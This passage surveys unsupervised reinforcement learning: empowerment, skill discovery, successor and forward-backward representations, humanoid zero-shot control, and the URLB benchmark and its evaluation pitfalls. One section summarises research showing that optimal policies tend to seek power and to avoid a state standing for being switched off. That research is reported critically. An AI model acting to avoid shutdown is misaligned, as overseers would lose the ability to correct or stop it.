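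Ji and colleagues make the same point with doors that work 77% of the time, but they treat the two lobbies as separate worlds. Their scaling gives the three-room world a variance of 3 and the two-room world a variance of 2, so the average rewards are 0.95 and 0.80. With equal variances, the averages would be 0.55 and 0.56, and the reversal would disappear. Their example therefore depends on the scaling, but their conclusion still holds, because the reversal returns when the doors are slightly more reliable, as in the table.

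The last row of the table violates the assumption that rewards vary equally in all directions. If the agent's skills control only rooms that never give reward, its empowerment doesn't help with the task. Ji and colleagues prove that this can happen with any amount of empowerment. Their general guarantee shrinks with the square root of the reward's smallest variance in any direction, so it vanishes if the variance is zero in even one direction.

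In continuous worlds, an agent can have high empowerment even when its skills earn almost the same return, and this can happen even if no one state is favoured. Suppose an arm can move its gripper to any of 1,024 exact positions, all within 1 cm of the same point, and then hold it there. With γ = 0.9 and equally likely skills, its empowerment is 0.9 × 10 = 9 bits. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the returns of any two skills, measured per step, differ by at most 2 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.018. Fitting more positions into the same space raises the empowerment without limit but doesn't raise the maximum difference in return. SEE's ant had the same problem with small leg movements. METRA's reward for distance reduces the problem, but none of these theorems covers METRA.

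### When the environment changes

Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) object in *Agent-centric learning* that control over one environment may be useless in another. In Minecraft, an agent that seeks empowerment might build a wooden fortress suited to its forest. If the agent then moves to a desert, the fortress no longer helps it, while an agent that had learned about materials and building methods could make a new shelter. None of the theorems above answers this objection, because each assumes that actions keep the same effects.

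The objection is stronger against empowered places than against skills. The fortress stays in the forest, but the ability to build one may carry over. Zhou and colleagues propose that the agent should instead seek control over its own library of knowledge, Z:

RepEmp(Z) = max over ω of I(Z′ ; ω | Z),

where ω is a sequence of operations on the library, such as combining two programs, and Z′ is the library that results. In their example, an agent learns short programs for playing melodies. It merges "go up" and "go down" into one program with a direction as input, which it can adapt more easily to the next tune.

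This measure could fail in the same way as ordinary empowerment, because a library may have many distinguishable versions that all play nearly the same music. Zhou and colleagues partly guard against this by considering a new program only if it has already helped with a task, but this filter brings back the need for tasks.

### Why optimal policies often keep options open

The hypothesis is that an agent that seeks options will do well at tasks. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines the converse, whether agents that already do as well as possible at a task seek options.

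Suppose a corridor leads left to one room and right to two, and the agent stays in the room it chooses. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the rooms, and the best room is on the left in two of them and on the right in four. The general proof works by swapping rewards. Whenever the left room is best, swapping its reward with that of a room on the right makes the right side best. This pairs every reward function that favours the left with one that favours the right, so those favouring the left can never outnumber those favouring the right. The proof works whenever the options on one side include a copy of those on the other.

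If the single room on the left represents being switched off, the optimal policy avoids it for most rewards. But "most" gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, whereas designers choose rewards on purpose. The theorems also cover only optimal policies in finite worlds, and trained agents are rarely optimal.

Turner and colleagues measure a state's options with POWER. They take the best return the agent can get from the state, leave out the reward for the state itself, scale the result per step, and average it over random rewards. POWER is close to J, except that the agent can use any policy instead of a fixed set of skills. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, lobby X has a POWER of 0.667 and lobby Y has a POWER of 0.675. POWER and J both rank Y higher, while potential empowerment ranks X higher.

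Even POWER doesn't always identify the action that is best for most tasks. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of the random rewards, and the second for two-thirds. POWER is an average, so a few very high returns can raise it without making the action optimal more often.

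## Testing whether the learned skills are useful

The theorems about empowerment and POWER describe ideal agents. To judge a trained agent, researchers have to measure its performance on a task, which depends on both its skills and how it uses them.

### Four ways to use skills

The simplest test is to run every skill, score each one with the new task's reward, and keep the best. Running 50 skills for one 1,000-step episode each takes 50,000 steps. This method fails if no single skill does the whole task.

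An agent can also fine-tune a skill by continuing to train the skill's network on the task's reward. Success is then harder to interpret, because the skill may have been close to the right behaviour, or the network may only have learned to process camera images well, which would help with almost any behaviour.

A higher-level policy can instead treat the skills as its actions. Park and colleagues tested GenDa's skills this way. The higher-level policy received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and it trained for 20,000 steps, or 40,000 when its observations were images. This test is demanding because each skill has to work from wherever the previous one stopped.

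Finally, an agent can compute a skill code directly from the new reward, without further training. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning. The agent must already have learned which code goes with which reward.

### Computing a skill from a reward

Suppose the agent describes each state with a list of numbers, φ(s), called features. A policy's successor features are the discounted total of these numbers that it can expect to collect:

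ψ(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | s₀ = s ].

If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = φ(s) · w, then the policy's expected return is ψ(s) · w. The agent can learn ψ before it knows the reward.

In the three-cell corridor, let each cell have a feature that is 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9 and a start in the middle, the successor features are (9, 1, 0) for going left, (0, 10, 0) for staying and (0, 1, 9) for going right. If a task gives a reward of 1 in the left cell and 0.3 in the middle, the three skills have values of 9.3, 3 and 0.3, so the agent goes left.

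*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) describes two ways to get behaviour from successor features. With a fixed set of skills, the agent can compare the value of each action under every skill and take the action with the highest value. It does this at each step, so it can switch skills along the way, and if its values are exact, it does at least as well as the best single skill. Universal successor features instead come with a policy for every weight vector w. Given examples of states and their rewards, the agent fits w to them by least squares and runs the matching policy.

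Both approaches work poorly when the reward isn't close to a weighted sum of the features. Suppose the corridor agent has only one feature, its position, which is −1, 0 or 1. If a task gives reward only in the middle cell, the best fit is w = 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer any cell.

The choice of features is therefore crucial. Di Ventura and colleagues describe one method, Hilbert representations, that learns features whose distances match the temporal distances between states and trains its policies on the same reward as METRA. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) takes a simpler approach, learning features that predict the next state's features, with a penalty that stops them from all becoming alike. The paper reports results competitive with more complex methods.

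Forward–backward representations learn the features and policies together. Two networks, F and B, approximate how much discounted time the policy for code z will spend in a future state s₊ after taking action a in state s:

discounted time in s₊ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s₊) ρ(s₊),

where ρ is the distribution of states in the training data. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes F as a summary of the agent's expected future and B as a summary of the possible routes to a state. The policy for code z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

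Given a new reward, the agent computes the code

z_r = E[ r(s) B(s) ],

where the average runs over states drawn from ρ. The value of an action under this reward is F(s, a, z) · z_r. When z = z_r, this is exactly what the policy already maximises, so the policy is optimal if F and B are exact. To reach a single state g, the agent uses the code B(g).

In the corridor, three dimensions are enough for an exact answer, and z_r can be the list of the three cells' rewards. A humanoid has far more states than the code has dimensions, so F and B can capture only the broad patterns in how states follow one another. Di Ventura and colleagues compared the errors of several methods in a four-room grid of 104 squares. Forward–backward representations avoid the error of fitting a reward to fixed features, but they introduce error when they compress predictions of future states. The total error was similar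 across methods.

These methods also need examples of states with their rewards. If the reward comes from a person watching the robot, for instance, the agent has to act before it can collect any. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) lets the agent explore with the policies it already has. At each step, the agent adds the return it predicts for each code's policy, based on the rewards seen so far, to its uncertainty about the features that policy would visit, and picks the code with the highest sum. If the features mark regions of a map, the uncertainty term steers the agent toward regions it has rarely visited. The method has so far been tested only in a nine-by-nine grid.

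### Results on humanoids

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of forward–backward representations. Its method, FB-CPR, adds a reward for moving like the people in 29 hours of motion-capture recordings. The agent trained for 30 million steps in simulation, then had to maximize 45 reward functions, reach 50 poses and follow 990 new recordings without further training. The table compares FB-CPR with ASE, an earlier zero-shot method that also learns from recordings, and with algorithms trained separately on each task.

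| Test | ASE | FB-CPR | Larger FB-CPR | Trained on each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on reward tasks | 106 | 152 | 180 | 250 |
| Poses reached | 22% | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| New recordings followed | 40% | 83% | 84% | 94% |

The comparison slightly favours the task-specific agents, because their scores on the first two tests come from the best of five runs, while FB-CPR's are averages. Fifty human evaluators judged that FB-CPR and the task-specific agent succeeded at about the same share of reward tasks, and found FB-CPR more human-like 83% of the time. Its return was lower partly because people don't move in ways that maximise a simple formula.

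The recordings also limited the agent. The standard version never reached any of the poses that involved sitting, lying down or doing push-ups, although agents trained on each pose did. Without recordings, forward–backward training tends to collapse to a few policies when its data cover the environment poorly, as Tirinzoni and colleagues saw with a simulated walker. But imitation doesn't account for all of the agent's performance, because removing the forward–backward value from the policy's objective made the results worse.

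In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) put the same kind of agent on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. They used 40 long motion recordings, varied the simulated physics during training and added penalties for unsafe movements. With one policy, the robot could walk at a given speed, crouch, raise its arms, copy a dance and get up after someone pulled it down. They demonstrated these behaviours on the robot but reported no success rates. In simulation, the deployable version scored 26% lower on reward tasks than an idealised version that had the full state and fixed physics.

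Li and colleagues computed each code from a random sample of stored states, and for one reward a few of the samples produced very poor behaviour, so a single successful demonstration may not be typical. Searching for a better code can help. With an extra 4 kg on its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg within five seconds, but it stood for more than 15 seconds after further trials in simulation improved the code.

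These agents come close to learning rewards for any task they might face. Each code stands for a reward function that the agent has learned and practised. But the humanoids relied on examples of movement that people supplied.

### Four measures and what they leave out

Many papers don't test their skills on tasks at all, or report other measures alongside the task results.

Researchers usually measure coverage by counting the squares an agent visits. Park and colleagues divided the floor into one-by-one squares and counted how many the robot visited in 48 episodes with random skills. This count doesn't show whether the robot can return to a square on purpose, and it doesn't measure anything other than position, such as posture.

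Mutual information measures whether skills differ, but a score from a trained classifier may reflect the classifier's quality as much as the skills'. Particle-based estimates avoid the classifier by using distances between sampled states. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, describe several methods that use distances to nearest neighbours to estimate entropy, and the same idea gives an estimate of mutual information. With m equally likely skills, many samples from each and states of D dimensions,

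I(Z ; S) ≈ log m + D × (average log-distance to the nearest neighbour in all the data − the same average within each skill).

If four skills occupy separate parts of a floor, each state's nearest neighbour belongs to the same skill, so the two averages are equal and the estimate is log 4 = 1.39 nats. If all four visit the same area equally, combining their data makes the points four times as dense and halves the distances, so the estimate is 1.39 − 2 × 0.69 = 0. As with a classifier, the maximum is log m. The estimate also depends on how the researcher scales the state. For example, a large random coordinate can hide a clear separation between skills in the other coordinates.

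The Vendi score estimates how many different skills the agent really has. A researcher chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical skills, and puts the similarities between all n skills in a matrix K. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ ).

Four skills with nothing in common score 4, four identical skills score 1, and two pairs of identical skills score 2. Lintunen measured similarity by how much the skills' trajectories overlapped. Eight untrained skills scored 2.6, and eight skills trained to maximise mutual information scored 7.6.

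VendiRL, the method in the same paper, uses the score as a reward. In a simple two-dimensional world, different similarity functions led to skills that spread out in different directions, moved far apart or covered areas of different sizes. The score therefore has meaning only with its similarity function, so results from papers that use different functions can't be compared.

The most direct measure of usefulness is downstream return, the reward the agent earns on tasks it receives after training. But this return depends on which tasks the researcher chooses and how the agent uses its skills.

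An example in a room of nine by nine squares shows how far the measures can disagree. The agent starts in the centre and has four skills, each lasting 80 steps. Mutual information and the Vendi score depend only on the final square, and two skills have a similarity of 1 if they end on the same square and 0 otherwise. On each task, the agent uses the skill that does best on that task.

| What the four skills do | Coverage | Mutual information | Vendi score | Task: end in the bottom-left corner | Task: end one square above the start |
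|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each stops on a different square next to the start | 6% | 2 bits | 4 | Fails | Succeeds |
| All follow the same spiral through every square, ending in the top-right corner | 100% | 0 | 1 | Fails | Fails |
| Each walks to a different corner | 41% | 2 bits | 4 | Succeeds | Fails |

The set with perfect coverage fails both tasks. The other two sets have the same mutual information and the same Vendi score, although each set succeeds at the task the other fails. If similarity instead falls by 10% for every step between the final squares, the Vendi score drops to 1.8 for the skills that stay close and 3.3 for those that go to the corners. This version gives higher scores to skills that end farther apart, which helps with the first task but not the second.

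### The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark

Papers on intrinsic rewards used to differ in their tasks, learning algorithms and amounts of training. Laskin and colleagues built their benchmark, URLB, to compare the rewards under the same conditions. It has three simulated bodies with four tasks each. A two-legged walker has to stand, walk, run and flip; a four-legged robot has to stand, walk, run and jump; and a robot arm has to reach four positions.

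Each agent practised for up to 2 million steps with an intrinsic reward, then had 100,000 steps of fine-tuning on a task. A score of 100% meant matching an agent trained on that task for 2 million steps. Laskin and colleagues ran every combination ten times, once with the body's coordinates as input and once with images, and tested eight methods:

- three that reward prediction error or uncertainty (ICM, Disagreement and RND);
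- two that reward spreading out over states (APT and ProtoRL);
- three that learn skills (DIAYN, SMM and APS).

The best methods reached 40% to 70%. With coordinates, agents that started from random weights did about as well as most of the pretrained agents. With images, pretraining helped more, but most methods scored 20% to 50% lower than they had with coordinates. In 9 of 18 comparisons, the score stayed flat or fell as pretraining got longer.

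The skill-based methods did worst as a group, and none had the highest average score on any task. This is strong evidence against using them as a starting point for fine-tuning, at least in their 2021 form. It's weaker evidence against the skills themselves, because fine-tuning continued from the pretrained weights, with no higher-level policy to combine skills. Laskin and colleagues also suggest that skill-based agents in particular may need better ways to adapt.

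One year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) reported a score of 93.59% for an agent learning from images. The agent learned a model of its world during pretraining, then planned with that model while fine-tuning on the task. Much of the original shortfall therefore probably came from how the earlier agents learned from images and adapted, not only from their intrinsic rewards.

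Skill discovery has changed too. METRA rewards distance in time, which none of the benchmark's three skill methods do, so their low ranking doesn't apply to METRA or its successors. But in the 2026 comparison by Keller and colleagues, which also used learned world models, agents trained with competence rewards still collected less useful experience than those trained with curiosity.

### People and agents in the same game

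People explore well without a score, so their behaviour might show which intrinsic reward is worth pursuing. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) explained the controls, but not the aim, of an easier version of Crafter to 24 adults and 26 children, who then played for up to 20 minutes. The researchers also trained agents on a novelty reward (NovelD), an entropy reward (APT) and a hand-written reward for the game's achievements, with 13 runs of a million steps for each.

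The adults outscored both groups of intrinsically motivated agents on every measure of exploration. The agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar scores. Agents with the hand-written reward beat the other agents on most measures and matched adults on the average number of achievements per episode.

The researchers then calculated the entropy of the states each player had visited, the information the player gained from new transitions, and the player's empowerment. Players with higher entropy and empowerment also made more progress in the game, but information gain had no consistent relationship with progress. By this measure, a player can gain plenty of information by trying actions that do nothing. Entropy rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest rewarding variety early in exploration and control later.

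The correlation supports empowerment as a measure of progress more than as a reward, because none of the agents trained on it. Part of the correlation may also come from how empowerment was calculated. The calculation added up one-step empowerment over all states, using only the transitions each player had experienced and treating untried actions as having random results. A player who crafts more tools sees more states and learns what more actions do, so the total rises with progress whatever the player was aiming for. The state description also included the inventory, which changes with many achievements.

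The entropy-trained agents ended with lower entropy than the other trained agents. APT maximises entropy in a learned representation of the state, while Lidayan and colleagues measured it in a description of the state that they had designed. An agent trained on a reward called "entropy" or "empowerment" may therefore score low on that quantity when another researcher measures it.

The study also recorded what players said to themselves. Among ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often unlocked more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). Lidayan and colleagues call this result preliminary. It doesn't show whether stating goals helps or whether children who are doing well have clearer goals to state.

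### Checking a claim

Researchers who claim that learned behaviour is useful should state what information the reward used. For example, DIAYN did much better on the half-cheetah when its classifier received only velocity. Choosing such features is a legitimate way to guide an agent, but it gives the agent part of the solution. A fair comparison gives every method the same features and also reports results with the full state.

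If researchers used the task's reward to choose the best skill, then finding that skill required a reward. Choosing the highest-scoring skill can also overstate how good it is, because its score may be partly luck. If 50 skills are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise, the highest score will be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average. Testing the chosen skill again on new episodes removes this bias. Comparing it with the best of 50 untrained policies shows how much the training contributed.

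Skill-discovery methods need to be compared with agents that simply seek novelty as well as with each other, because those agents may do just as well. Disagreement, a novelty-seeking method, beat neural reward functions on the humanoid's running task but did much worse than them on the ant, so the comparison needs more than one body.

When there are only a few runs, a small difference between methods may be due to chance. In an easy maze, Park and colleagues' four-legged robot succeeded 33% of the time with GenDa and 14% with CSF, over four runs each, with spreads of 33 and 28 points. If these spreads are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is about 22 points, more than the 19-point gap. Four runs were enough to distinguish the methods when the humanoid started from random points, because GenDa's lead over CSF was far too large to be due to chance.

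Finally, any measure of how fast an agent learns a task should include the practice that came before it. On URLB, pretraining and fine-tuning for one task take 2.1 million steps, compared with 2 million for an agent trained directly. For all four of a body's tasks, the totals are 2.4 million and 8 million. But most pretrained agents never matched the directly trained ones, so their totals should be compared with the number of steps direct training needs to reach the same scores, which may be far fewer than 2 million per task.
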